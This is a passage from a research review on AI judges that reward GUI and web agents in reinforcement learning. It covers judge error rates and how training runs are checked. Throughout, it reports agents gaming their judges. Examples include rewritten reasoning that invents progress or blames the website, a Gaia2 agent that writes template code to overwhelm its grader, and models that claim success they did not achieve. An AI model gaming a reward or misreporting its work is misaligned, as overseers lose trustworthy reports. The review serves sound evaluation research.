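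Judges are not always lenient. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone episodes and found accuracies from 76% to 91%. For two of the models, it also examined the episodes that at least four of five methods got wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78 such episodes, 71 of them false acceptances, and GPT-5-mini had 48, 30 of them wrongful rejections. GPT-5-mini leans towards acceptance in the table above, however, so the direction of a judge's errors evidently depends on the prompt and the episodes as well as the model.

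Both models sometimes accepted a screen because it looked right, without checking what it showed, a weakness that matters for the unsaved alarm. This accounts for 8 of GPT-5-mini's 18 false acceptances and 17 of Qwen's 71. Most of Qwen's other false acceptances came from partly finished tasks or ignored conditions, such as a request for the nearest car park. Wang and colleagues also checked whether judges favour agents from their own model family, a concern when a developer trains an agent with a related judge. They found no systematic favouritism, and the Qwen judge was harsher on failed episodes from a Qwen agent.

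Labels that come from checkers instead of people can distort these comparisons, because when a checker wrongly rejects a successful episode, a judge that accepts it is counted as wrong. *OSReward* tests eight judges on desktop episodes from the benchmark OSWorld and finds that 88% of their errors were false acceptances. The share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37% once episodes ran past 16 steps, which the paper attributes to the judge seeing only the last five screenshots. But an episode counted as a failure if OSWorld's own checker rejected it. On the web benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied, the checkers passed only 55.9% of the episodes that experts considered successful. One checker accepted only a park's name as the answer, so it rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park.

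*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) looks for wrongful rejections of this kind in 150 episodes that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two vision-language models review the episodes. If they share the usual leniency of model judges, they will overstate how often the benchmarks were wrong. The audit also cannot detect false acceptances, because it includes no episodes that the benchmarks' checkers passed.

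### How the agent's text affects the verdict

*OSReward* also measures which parts of the record the judges depend on, by rerunning some of them on the same episodes with one thing changed at a time. The tests that removed part of the input used twelve judges. The researchers recorded the change in accuracy and the share of verdicts that flipped in either direction.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flip |
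|---|---|---|
| Show a different selection of screenshots | Under 0.5 points | 5% to 7% |
| Keep the input and sample the verdict again | About none | 6% to 9% |
| Remove the reasoning, keep the actions | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Remove both reasoning and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

The changes to the screenshots included showing the last three instead of the last five, or the first one and the last two. The second row is the baseline for the others, because a judge samples its output with some randomness and can give two different verdicts on identical input. Changing the screenshots flipped no more verdicts than this randomness did, while removing all the text flipped about three times as many.

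Removing only the agents' reasoning flipped 11.6% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Since each flip makes a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right, about 6.7% of all verdicts became wrong and 4.9% became right. Some of these flips are noise, but the reasoning seems to have misled the judges almost as often as it helped them. Removing the actions as well lowered accuracy much more, especially on websites, where text the agent typed may no longer be visible in the last few screenshots.

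The experiment shows that judges gain little from a few extra screenshots. It doesn't show how they would do with none, because every variant kept at least the final screenshot. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the verdict depends mainly on the text even when the judge can see the screen. Deleting the text also removes an entire source of evidence, while deleting a few screenshots may remove little, because adjacent ones often look alike.

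The difference between reasoning and actions matters when an agent learns to claim success, because the agent can write anything in its reasoning. The action log records a tap on Save only if the agent tapped there, although the tap may have had no effect. In one *OSReward* task, the agent had to run a particular command in a terminal. The command never appears on the screen and the agent never obtained its output, but the judge marked the task complete based on the agent's own account, despite the warning in the prompt.

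### Rewriting what the agent says it did

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests what happens when an agent writes false reasoning, which deleting the reasoning cannot show. A language model rewrote the agent's reasoning at each step of 800 recorded web episodes, using only what had happened up to that point. The actions and screenshots were unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the rewritten reasoning.

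In one episode, the user wanted a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. In its original reasoning, the agent wrote that it needed to select March 30, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the wrong date and failed the episode. After the reasoning was rewritten to state that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed it, the judge passed the episode, although the wrong click was still in the record.

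The researchers tried five kinds of rewriting on nine judges. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound either more confident or more careful. The other three added false content: invented progress, invented faults in the website, or a reinterpretation of the task that made partial work look sufficient. Invented progress had the largest effect. For GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small open model, it raised the share of accepted failures by 20 to 30 percentage points. It reversed 41.8% of GPT-4o's correct failure verdicts. A more confident style added 5 to 10 points.

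Stronger judges resisted the rewritten reasoning better, but not completely. When it blamed the website, false acceptances rose by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for o4-mini. Misreading the screenshots explains only part of the problem, because invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false acceptances by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions. Judges with similar scores on the original episodes also differed in how easily the rewriting misled them, so a developer cannot infer resistance to false claims from an ordinary accuracy test.

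In a smaller experiment, two live agents built on GPT-5-mini attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. Their real success rates were almost identical, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's rate by 22.9 percentage points and GLM-4.1V overestimated it by 19.6. The paper acknowledges that the instructions may also have changed what the agents did, which is why the rewriting experiment holds the actions fixed.

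An agent can make false claims without giving up its chance of real success, because it can try its best and claim progress whatever happens. Stopping on the unsaved alarm screen does give up that chance, so an agent that improves at the task can earn more reward by being honest. Suppose honest tries succeed 20% of the time, and false claims raise the judge's acceptance of failures by 27 points, as they did with GPT-4o, without affecting its acceptance of successes. The judged pass rate then rises by 0.8 × 27 ≈ 22 points while the checked pass rate stays the same. This gain shrinks as the agent improves, but it disappears only when the agent succeeds every time. False claims also reduce D by 0.27, which weakens the reward for learning the real task.

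Telling the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning helped some judges more than others. For invented progress, the warning cut the rise in false acceptances from 27 to 18 points with GPT-4o, but only from 36 to 32 with Pixtral-12B, another small open model. Taking the majority of many sampled verdicts also gave only partial protection. Hiding the reasoning keeps its false claims from the judge, but judges then recognized fewer real successes, with a drop of up to 13 points for o4-mini. *Gaming the Judge* suggests that judges need the reasoning to make sense of the actions, and concludes that such measures mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at telling real from invented progress.

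### How extra screenshots can hide the decisive one

Wan and colleagues found that showing a judge more screenshots, an obvious remedy if text is easy to fake, can make its verdicts less accurate. They selected 123 episodes in which one screenshot was enough to settle the outcome, and gave the judge that screenshot along with increasing numbers of others from the same episode. The judge was CUAJudge, running on Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads all the images at once.

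Precision fell from 56% to 45% as screenshots were added, while the share of successes that the judge accepted rose slightly. For every 100 successes it accepted, it accepted about 79 failures at the start and 122 at the end. A control test for input length used meaningless images of the same length instead. The overall score held steady up to eight images and then improved, so the decline came from the content of the added screenshots.

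A policy might exploit this by visiting many relevant-looking screens, although the experiment did not test that. The experiment covers one small judge, and the selection of episodes matters, because extra screenshots can only distract when a single one settles the outcome. In ordinary episodes the evidence may be spread over several screens, and Wang and colleagues found that going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points on phones. *OSReward* found no trend between one and 16 screenshots. Rosset and colleagues note that many screenshots bury the decisive detail, while the last few may not contain it. Either problem helps an agent that made a mistake early in a long episode.

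### Why a recorded error rate is only a starting value

All these recordings come from agents that had not trained against the judge under test, yet the judge's error still depends on the agent being evaluated. On the WebArena tasks in Lù and colleagues' study, the GPT-4o judge overestimated the success rate of an agent built on Llama 3.3 by 5 points (27.6%, against 22.4% according to experts) and that of an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points (52.6% against 33.3%). Reinforcement learning also changes the agent, moving it toward whatever behavior the judge rewards.

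The rewriting experiments show that a judge would reward invented progress, but they used a separate model that was told to invent it. A policy in training might never start to write that way. If it did, the effect could be larger than the one measured, because a policy receives a verdict from the judge on every attempt, while the rewriting model received no feedback.

Recorded tests can also miss rare weaknesses. If a certain convincing screen appears in one failure out of 1,000, there is a 56% chance that none of *OSReward*'s 579 failures contains it. If half the episodes failed in a training run like that of Yang and colleagues, which had about 54,000 episodes, the judge could reward that screen about 27 times, even if the policy did not change.

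## Training runs scored by a second verdict

To measure J and G in a real training run, a developer scores the same episodes with both the judge and a checker. The developer uses the judge's verdict in the reward and only logs the checker's, so the checker measures what the agent achieves without affecting what it learns.

### One set of episodes, two verdicts

Wan and colleagues ran this experiment in their SeekJudge paper. The tasks came from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark in which a program checks the result of each task. The agent was Qwen3-VL-8B, the small open model that accepted 40% of failures when *OSReward* tested it as a judge. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three task groups: the Chrome browser, the slide editor Impress, and the operating system (OS). At every GRPO step, the policy made eight attempts at each of eight tasks, so a 75-step run produced 4,800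 episodes.

They repeated the training with four different rewards. One was the verdict of OSWorld's own checker. The others came from three judges: SeekJudge, which examines one screenshot at a time; CUAJudge, which reads several screenshots in a single input; and OS-Themis, from the paper *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which checks an episode milestone by milestone. The table shows how the pass rates changed, in percentage points, averaged over the three groups of tasks. (Small mismatches come from rounding.)

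| Reward | Rise in J | Rise in G | Unconfirmed gain | J − G at the start | J − G at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checker | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | +25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | +2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

A developer who saw only J would have picked the CUAJudge run as the best of the four by a wide margin. The checker confirmed only 17% of that run's rise in J, compared with 69% for SeekJudge and 63% for OS-Themis. When rewarded by the checker, the same model gained 16 points of real success on these tasks, about three times its gain under CUAJudge.

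A judge with a small unconfirmed gain can still be a poor source of reward. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain of the three judges, but the agent trained with it learned no more than the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was much stricter than the checker. At the start, at least 17 of every 100 episodes were successes that it rejected, so the policy often got no reward for doing the task properly.

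### From stricter than the checker to more lenient

CUAJudge passed 7.4 percentage points fewer episodes than the checker at the start of training and 17.7 points more by the end. This gap equals the share of episodes it wrongly accepted minus the share it wrongly rejected, so at least 17.7% of episodes at the end were false acceptances by the checker's standard. The checker's pass rate averaged about 45% over the run, which puts CUAJudge's at roughly 65% by the end. At least a quarter of the episodes rewarded at that point had therefore failed the checker.

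Some of the 25-point gain could still be harmless. If the agent learned to finish on a screen that shows its work, as in the alarm list example, CUAJudge would reject fewer real successes and J would rise without any cheating. Recorded episodes give a rough idea of how much this could explain. On OmniGUIRewardBench, a set of 1,409 episodes that Li and colleagues assembled and labelled using the source benchmarks' own checkers, CUAJudge accepted 78% of successes and about 8% of failures. If 43% of early attempts succeeded, those rates imply about 9.5 wrongful rejections and 4.5 false acceptances per 100 episodes, a gap of −5, which is not far from the −7.4 observed.

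On this estimate, false acceptances rose by at least 13 points, more than half of the unconfirmed gain. The share of failures that CUAJudge accepted would have risen from about 8% to at least a third. The estimate assumes that CUAJudge made similar errors on the early training episodes and the recorded ones. If CUAJudge had accepted the same share of failures throughout training, false acceptances would have fallen, because the number of failures fell slightly.

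CUAJudge's results on recorded episodes gave little warning of this. Wan and colleagues also tested the judges on 278 hard episodes that people had labelled. Of the episodes that CUAJudge accepted, 78.6% were real successes when it ran on GPT-5-mini and 72.0% when it ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. The figure for SeekJudge was 68.6%. The judge with the better precision on recordings had six times the unconfirmed gain in training. (SeekJudge did better on F1, a score that combines precision with the share of real successes accepted.)

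The paper doesn't describe how the policies got the extra passes. They may have left screens that looked finished, claimed success or stopped early. The two pass rates show that the policies moved towards episodes that CUAJudge accepts and the checker rejects, but identifying the cheat would require reading those episodes.

### Success on tasks outside training

The researchers also tested each policy on tasks it had not trained on, using OSWorld's checker to determine success. They did this for Qwen3-VL-8B and a second agent model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The table gives average success over the three groups of tasks.

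| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checker | 30.2% | 22.9% |
| SeekJudge | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| CUAJudge | 25.1% | 24.5% |
| OS-Themis | 25.6% | 22.5% |

Each figure averages five evaluations, one every 15 training steps, so it measures performance over the whole run rather than that of the finished agent. Scores varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 points when comparing two rewards on the same agent model. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 6.5 points lower when trained with CUAJudge than with SeekJudge, a difference of about four standard errors.

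CUAJudge and OS-Themis produced almost the same result as Qwen3-VL-8B, despite unconfirmed gains of 25.0 and 2.9 points respectively. Averaged over both agent models, test success under each of these judges was lower at the end of training than at step 15, while it rose steadily under the checker. Falling success on new tasks is therefore a poor test for reward hacking, because it can result from a judge that the policy exploits or, apparently, from one that rejects too much good work.

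The results for UI-TARS are less clear. The agent trained with CUAJudge did slightly better than the one trained with the checker, by about one standard error. The published J and G figures cover only Qwen3-VL-8B, so they don't show whether UI-TARS exploited CUAJudge less or gained enough real skill to make up for the exploitation.

SeekJudge beat the checker by an average of 3.3 points across both agent models, about 2.9 times the standard error. But on the training tasks, the checker's reward had raised G by 16.0 points and SeekJudge's by 9.5. The policy attempted each training task between 200 and 400 times, so the agent trained on the checker's reward may have learned those tasks more than general skills. It might also have learned to satisfy the checker without doing what the user wanted. The experiment cannot detect this because the same program supplies both J and G in that run, which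 makes the unconfirmed gain zero by construction.

### Few tasks, few repeats and heavy smoothing

The groups had only 12 to 24 training tasks each. In the OS group of 12, a single task accounts for about 8% of the episodes. If the policy found a screen on one task that fooled the judge every time, that task alone could noticeably change the group's result. Averaging over three groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

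Wan and colleagues used three pairs of repeated runs to estimate a standard deviation between runs of about 2.2 points for success on training tasks. They give no such figure for the unconfirmed gain. The difference between SeekJudge's 4.2 points and OS-Themis's 2.9 is too small to rank the two, but CUAJudge's 25.0 is far enough from both that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Scoring the same episodes twice also reduces the role of chance, since an unusually easy batch of tasks raises J and G together.

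Smoothing makes the timing harder to read. Both pass rates are exponential moving averages with a weight of 0.95, which normally means that each new value is 95% the previous average and 5% the latest batch. The average lags the data by up to 19 steps, a quarter of the run. If a pass rate rises steadily, the smoothed curve shows only about three-quarters of the rise. A jump in the last five steps would appear at less than a quarter of its true size. Cheating can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, so the true gap at the end of the CUAJudge run may have been larger than 17.7 points.

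The comparison between judges is also somewhat uneven. SeekJudge rates an episode on several scales, and a small statistical model turns these ratings into a score. For the training runs, the researchers fitted that model to about 1,000 episodes from the untrained agent, using labels from OSWorld's checker. This tuned SeekJudge in advance to agree with the program that supplies G, on tasks from the same three groups, while CUAJudge and OS-Themis received no such tuning.

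To test how much this mattered, the researchers trained UI-TARS on Impress with a version of the score fitted to recorded benchmarks. Test success was 36.5%, against 38.8% with the original version and 30.4% with the checker's reward, so SeekJudge kept its advantage on new tasks in that setting. But the researchers reported only success rates for this rerun, so the adjustment may still account for part of SeekJudge's low unconfirmed gain. The recorded benchmarks also included OmniGUIRewardBench, which takes its labels from checkers and more than half of its episodes from OSWorld.

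SeekJudge's reward is also a continuous score with an added term for the quality of individual steps, while the other judges return pass or fail. A policy can raise such a score without turning a failure into a pass, so J captures SeekJudge's reward less completely than the others'. The continuous score doesn't explain the whole result, because test success was still 35.9% when the researchers reduced SeekJudge to a pass-or-fail verdict for UI-TARS on Impress.

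### When the checker is wrong

A checker that wrongly rejects successes can inflate the unconfirmed gain. Wan and colleagues report that in the blind review of 71 disagreements mentioned earlier, which used episodes from OmniGUIRewardBench, the reviewer sided with the Codex judge over the rule-based checkers 48 times. By that count, the checkers were wrong on about 5% of the roughly 1,000 episodes, excluding any on which both verdicts were wrong.

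*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit that included 57 episodes OSWorld had scored as failures. Two groups of people independently reviewed many of them, including all those on which the two model reviewers disagreed. Eight of the 57 (14%) were correct runs that the checker had rejected. Another two involved impossible tasks, one of which was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

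These figures put a rough limit on how much of CUAJudge's result could be due to the checker's errors. Near the end of that run, the checker was rejecting about 53% of episodes. If 14% of those were real successes, and CUAJudge accepted all of them, they would account for between 7 and 8 of the 17.7 points. Even an error rate of 25%, near the upper end of the uncertainty range for a sample of 57, would account for only 13. The checker's errors could also explain the growth of the gap only if they were rare at the start and became common during training.

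That could happen to some extent. A policy might settle on a valid method that the checker doesn't recognise, and GRPO would reinforce it because the judge accepts it. The 14% comes from agents that had not trained against CUAJudge, so it has the same weakness as a judge's error rate on recorded episodes. Still, checker errors could explain a 25-point gain only if they were much more common than either study found.

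The opposite error, in which the checker accepts an unfinished task, would hide cheating. If the judge also accepts the task, J and G rise together and the unconfirmed gain stays at zero. The audit of recorded failures cannot reveal such cases. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers rule-based checkers accept on maths problems are correct, although the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. But a program that inspects files and settings may have different weaknesses from one that compares answers.

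### A web agent trained with three judges

Live websites usually have no checker to supply G, so Yang and colleagues, whose web agent was an earlier example of a training cycle, compared three runs with different judges. One run used GPT-4.1. Another used an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 12,500 episodes labeled with GPT-4.1's verdicts. The last used Qwen3-VL-8B without extra training.

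Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on three web benchmarks from 52.0% to 68.4% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and to 68.3% with the specially trained judge. With the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, training reward was higher but evaluated success was lower, the mismatch described earlier, which Yang and colleagues call clear reward hacking. They present this result as a pair of curves without stating the values, and they don't describe how the agent's behavior changed.

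Leniency alone could produce much of that pattern. A judge that accepts 40% of ordinary failures gives a higher average reward from the first step, whatever the policy does. It also separates successes from failures less well, so the agent learns real skills more slowly and may end with a lower success rate. To establish that cheating spread, the researchers would need to show that the judge accepted a growing share of failures during training. Also scoring the Qwen3-VL-8B run's episodes with GPT-4.1 would have provided a useful second verdict.

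Training reward and evaluated success can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the judge. In one experiment, the policy was updated three times on each batch of episodes instead of twice. Training reward stayed high, but evaluated success peaked early and then declined. In another, the agent imitated its own accepted episodes. Its training reward was competitive at first, but its evaluated success fell below 30%, while the usual method reached more than 50%. These problems can't by themselves explain a difference between runs that varied only the judge, but they show why a gap between training reward and evaluated success is weaker evidence of reward hacking than two verdicts on the same episodes.

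The reward rules suggest one way the agent could have exploited Qwen3-VL-8B. The judge assesses an episode only if the agent declares itself done and gives a final answer, and an episode that runs out of steps gets zero. If the agent is stuck on a task it cannot finish, stopping and giving an answer earns 0.4 on average from a judge that accepts 40% of failures, compared with 0.1 from one that accepts 10%. A lenient judge therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to claim success on such tasks. It is unknown whether the policy learned to do this.

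The reference in this comparison is also a model, GPT-4.1, which scored the evaluation curves. In one run, GPT-4.1 had also supplied the reward. The specially trained judge had learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts. Any cheat that fools GPT-4.1 could therefore raise both curves in these runs. The final benchmark scores come from other models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reduces this risk. But they also have to infer the outcome from a record, and GPT-4o accepted 31% of failures as successes in *OSReward*'s test.

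Yang and colleagues also manually inspected 100 episodes that had been scored as failures, and attributed 9% of them to unclear tasks or judging errors. Because the sample contained no episodes scored as successes, they could not detect false acceptances. The comparison is therefore better evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B was a poor training judge than that GPT-4.1 was a safe one.

### Shorter episodes with better results

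A developer might track episode length to detect early stopping. In the main training run of Yang and colleagues, the average length fell from 14.0 steps at the start to 8.9 after 80 rounds of training. On its own, this drop looks like an agent learning to quit before finishing the task.

Over the same period, the agent's success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 long web tasks, rose from 47.0% before reinforcement learning to 67.0% after the full training, with o4-mini as the evaluator. During training, success rose most on the hardest tasks, by 22.3 points. An agent that mainly learned to stop early should have struggled most on tasks that need many steps.

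The episodes could have become shorter without reward hacking. The agent can take several actions in one step, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. Training also limited it to 15 steps at first and gave no reward if it ran out of time, which encouraged it to avoid detours. Similarly, a phone agent that learned to open the clock app without first searching the settings menu would take fewer steps and still set the alarm in full.

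Yang and colleagues removed length averaging, which favours short accepted episodes, from their version of GRPO, so it isn't responsible here. They removed it to avoid weakening the signal from tasks that need longer episodes.

The agent's reasoning also grew longer during training. It summarised earlier attempts more often, explained what was blocking it, and argued that it had met each condition of the task. The judge never received the reasoning behind each step in these runs, so the longer arguments could affect the reward only by changing the agent's actions or its answer. If the judge had read the reasoning, its growth might have meant that the agent was learning to persuade the judge.

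The agent could still be stopping early on some tasks. The average success rate can rise while the agent learns to abandon a small group of tasks that the evaluator wrongly marks as complete. A better test would measure the share of short, accepted episodes that an independent checker rejects, and whether that share grows during training.

### Other runs with an outside test

Other GUI projects have tested their trained agents with checkers, but mostly on separate tasks. Wan and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared model-based rewards only with one another or with the untrained agent. Such tests can show whether real success improved, but not how much of the rise in training reward was genuine.

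Li and colleagues trained two phone agents on 96 generated tasks with several judges and tested the agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with its own programmed checks. The names in brackets are the models the judges ran on.

| Training judge | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI (Qwen3-VL-235B) | 46.1% | 51.7% |
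| OS-Themis (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis (Qwen3-VL-235B) | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Training with every judge produced some improvement, so any exploitation of the judges did not cancel out all the gains. The smaller agent, though, gained less than one point from training with ZeroGUI. The policy may have exploited the judge, or it may have learned little from the judge's rewards, and we cannot tell which from the table. The paper also tracks a validation score during training, but this score combines programmed checks on some tasks with the judge's verdicts on others. A rise could come from either, so the score cannot replace separate figures for J and G.

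A larger run trained the smaller agent on 1,024 tasks, with four attempts at each. Average reward grew, and AndroidWorld success rose from 45.3% to 55.6%. OS-Themis did worse in the OSWorld experiment, where success on new tasks ended lower than it had been at step 15. The two runs had similar numbers of episodes (about 4,100 and 4,800), but the OSWorld run repeated a few tasks hundreds of times. A policy that attempts each task only four times has less opportunity to find a screen that fools the judge on that task. However, the cause of the difference remains uncertain, because the 1,024-task run also penalised the policy for moving far from its starting behaviour and the projects used different benchmarks.

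*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent desktop experiment, trained the same small agent on 206 OSWorld tasks with rewards from three frozen judges, changing only the judge between runs. The paper's own judge can inspect the computer after the agent stops. On recorded OSWorld episodes, it agreed with the checker 82.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for ZeroGUI and 73.7% for an untrained version of the same design. Its rewards raised the agent's success rate by 3.2 points overall and by 5.4 points on 74 new tasks that involve several applications.

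Success here means solving a task at least once in four attempts, as judged by OSWorld's checker. This shows whether the agent can do a task at all, but it is a weak test for cheating. An agent that completes a task once and falsely reports success the other three times gets the same credit as one that completes it every time. The judge had also learned from OSWorld's checker, so it may have learned any errors the checker makes, and the final test would miss them too.

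## What developers report from their own training runs

Developers' papers and technical reports sometimes describe what the agent does in the episodes that its judge wrongly accepts, which J and G don't show. The best-documented cases involve text that the agent writes. Developers also describe agents that stop early or leave the screen looking as if the task were finished, but they rarely show that the agent learned this from a judge's reward.

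### Template code in place of an answer

The fullest account is Meta's *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, chats and a calendar. The agent acts through tool calls, structured text commands such as "send this message to the user". Its tasks resemble those of a phone agent, but it is not a GUI agent because it never sees a screen.

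A scoring program compares the agent's write actions (those that change something or send a message) with a list that human annotators prepared. It compares exact values, such as an email's ID, directly. For free text, a language model receives the user's task, the agent's text and the reference text, and decides whether the two texts are equivalent. Froger and colleagues used the program's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning.

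The agent found a weakness in search tasks, where it looks up information and reports an answer. One task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most scheduled events. In its message, the agent announced a finding and included a label for the most common contact, but wrote a long string of conditional template code where the name should have been. The judge passed the message even though it contained no usable information. During training, the agent had learned to write increasingly complex strings of this kind, which overwhelmed the judge.

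Search tasks were an easy target because the only write action they require is the final message. That leaves almost nothing for the exact comparisons to test, so the verdict depends on the language model. That model had the correct answer in its input, whereas a judge of GUI episodes usually has no reference answer and must infer what a correct result looks like.

Froger and colleagues added the same check on the text's style to every task, and report that it prevented reward hacking in later experiments. They don't say how many episodes contained the code, how they first noticed it, or how real success changed while it spread.

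Their accuracy figures come from recorded episodes, so they provide little evidence about such a cheat. In a set of 450 hand-labelled episodes, 99% of those the scoring program accepted were real successes, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model that judged the whole episode in one prompt. Froger and colleagues also tested the program on deliberately altered versions of correct actions, but they note that such tests catch only the behaviour a developer anticipates.

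### Learning to claim success

The template code only resembles a false report of success, since the agent never stated a wrong answer. Direct claims of success appear in training on text tasks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained with a judge that scores written responses against a rubric, a list of criteria. As training went on, the model increasingly stated that its response satisfied the rubric, even when the response lacked the required derivation or explanation. The judge could give these responses high scores.

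To measure the effect, the researchers searched responses from different stages of training for phrases that claim correctness, then had a second model regrade the responses that contained them. This model's new instructions were to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The researchers removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. The search finds only listed phrases, so it would miss claims made in unusual words.

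*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related problem, "reward hacking through self-praise", in a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Its developers take part of the reward from a rule-based check, which flattering text cannot influence. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) also describes a mixed reward, for a GUI agent. One part measures whether the agent chose the right kind of action and how close its taps landed to the target. Another is a model's score for qualities such as fluency and reasoning. The agent could raise the model's score by writing more polished reasoning, but this would not raise its score for actions.

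A GUI agent could learn to make false claims in the same way. *Gaming the Judge* found that invented progress changes the verdicts of judges that read an agent's reasoning, and the text accounts show that training can teach a model to write such claims. But these two findings come from different kinds of systems. Yang and colleagues report that a GUI agent they trained hacked its judge, but they don't describe what it learned to do.

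### Screens that look finished before the work is done

The closest training example of a scene that looks finished but isn't involves a robot. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model decided whether to reward an agent attempting an assembly task, based on the images so far, the instruction and a general-purpose prompt. The reward it gave rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The researchers could see this because the environment also supplied the true reward. To fix the problem, they used demonstrations to improve the judge's prompt.

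In the terms used for GUI agents, J rose while G stayed at zero. The judge was already rewarding incomplete states, so the agent only had to reach them more often. A half-finished assembly that the judge mistakes for a finished one would be enough, without a deceptive pose like that of the 2017 robot that placed its manipulator in front of the camera.

GUI agents leave some tasks looking finished when they are not. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on an agent from Alibaba, lists "premature completion" among six recurring errors. The agent prepares the intended result but declares success before the last action needed for it to take effect, such as sending a message, submitting a form or saving an edit, as in the unsaved alarm example.

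But the report treats premature completion as a mistake in choosing actions, and its description doesn't suggest that a judge was involved. The developers corrected it at a separate stage, with examples that target the error and a reward for each action. In the later stage, which rewards whole episodes, programs test the final state of the device. Vision-language models help check these programs and select the examples that the agent imitates.

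An agent could pick up the habit by imitation, without any reinforcement learning. If a developer trains it to copy episodes that a lenient judge accepted, and some of those episodes leave a form unsaved, the agent is trained to do the same. The Qwen-UI-Agent developers reduce this risk by having the judge pick out the steps that correctly advance the task, instead of accepting or rejecting whole episodes.

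### Giving up and stopping early

The evidence that judges teach agents to stop early is even weaker. To justify a penalty, *MobileGUI-RL* (2025) makes the general claim that agents with sparse rewards often learn to give up early on difficult tasks, but it presents no run in which a judge rewarded this. Its judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, sees the instruction and the last few screenshots.

If the judge rejects an episode, the penalty is largest for an immediate stop and shrinks steadily to zero at the 25-step limit. A rejected episode receives 80% of the maximum penalty at 5 steps and 20% at 20 steps. This discourages the agent from giving up early when the judge detects the failure. It doesn't discourage early stops that the judge accepts, because accepted episodes carry no penalty and earn a bonus for being short. Like a discount factor, that bonus can favour skipping the last steps.

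The paper compares this reward with a plain reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. On AndroidWorld, the smaller agent's success rate was 30.0% with the full reward and 23.5% with the plain one, and the larger agent's was 44.8% and 35.5%. AndroidWorld's own programs check the results, so the full reward did produce more real success. However, the comparison changes the bonus and the penalty together, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to the bonus.

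A preference for short episodes can also enter before reinforcement learning starts. Yang and colleagues collected four demonstrations of each task from a larger model, discarded those that GPT-4.1 rejected, and kept the shortest of the rest. If GPT-4.1 had wrongly accepted an attempt that stopped too soon, this rule would tend to select it over longer attempts that completed the task. Their agent's later results give no sign of serious harm.

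### A stricter judge for BlueLM-GUI

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) comes from the phone maker vivo, which trained an agent on hundreds of real phones and some emulators. The phones run current apps with live network connections and signed-in accounts. A language-model judge reads the goal, everything the agent wrote and did, and the screen at every step.

Under the original rules, the judge gave a single overall verdict and could pass an episode that met any one of several conditions. For the weekday alarm, the conditions might be that the time reads 7:30, the five weekdays are selected, and the alarm appears in the list. The unsaved editing screen would satisfy such a rule just by showing 7:30.

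The developers replaced this with small conditions that must all hold, and tied each one to a particular frame of the recording. They also had the judge assess every episode five times. In the alarm example, the judge would now have to find the new alarm in a frame that shows the list, and the recording of an agent that stopped on the editing screen has no such frame.

The agent trained with the old judge had a success rate of 72.52% on the developers' own benchmark, and the one trained with the new judge had 77.42%. The benchmark has 150 tasks, so the difference is about seven tasks, and the developers don't report the spread across repeated runs for this comparison. The success rate also depends on models, because several model judges, each with its own rules, must agree that an episode succeeded. Experts decide when the judges disagree. This is stricter than using one judge, but it is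 not a checker, and the experts would never see a screen that fooled all the judges.

The report shows that the reward was noisy and lenient, but not that the agent exploited it. The developers warn that when a judge mistakenly scores an episode too highly, training keeps reinforcing that episode's behaviour. They give no example of a behaviour that spread this way, and they don't report how often the old judge accepted failures early in training compared with late. The new judge may have stopped the agent from exploiting the old judge's errors, or it may have given a clearer signal from which the agent learned faster.

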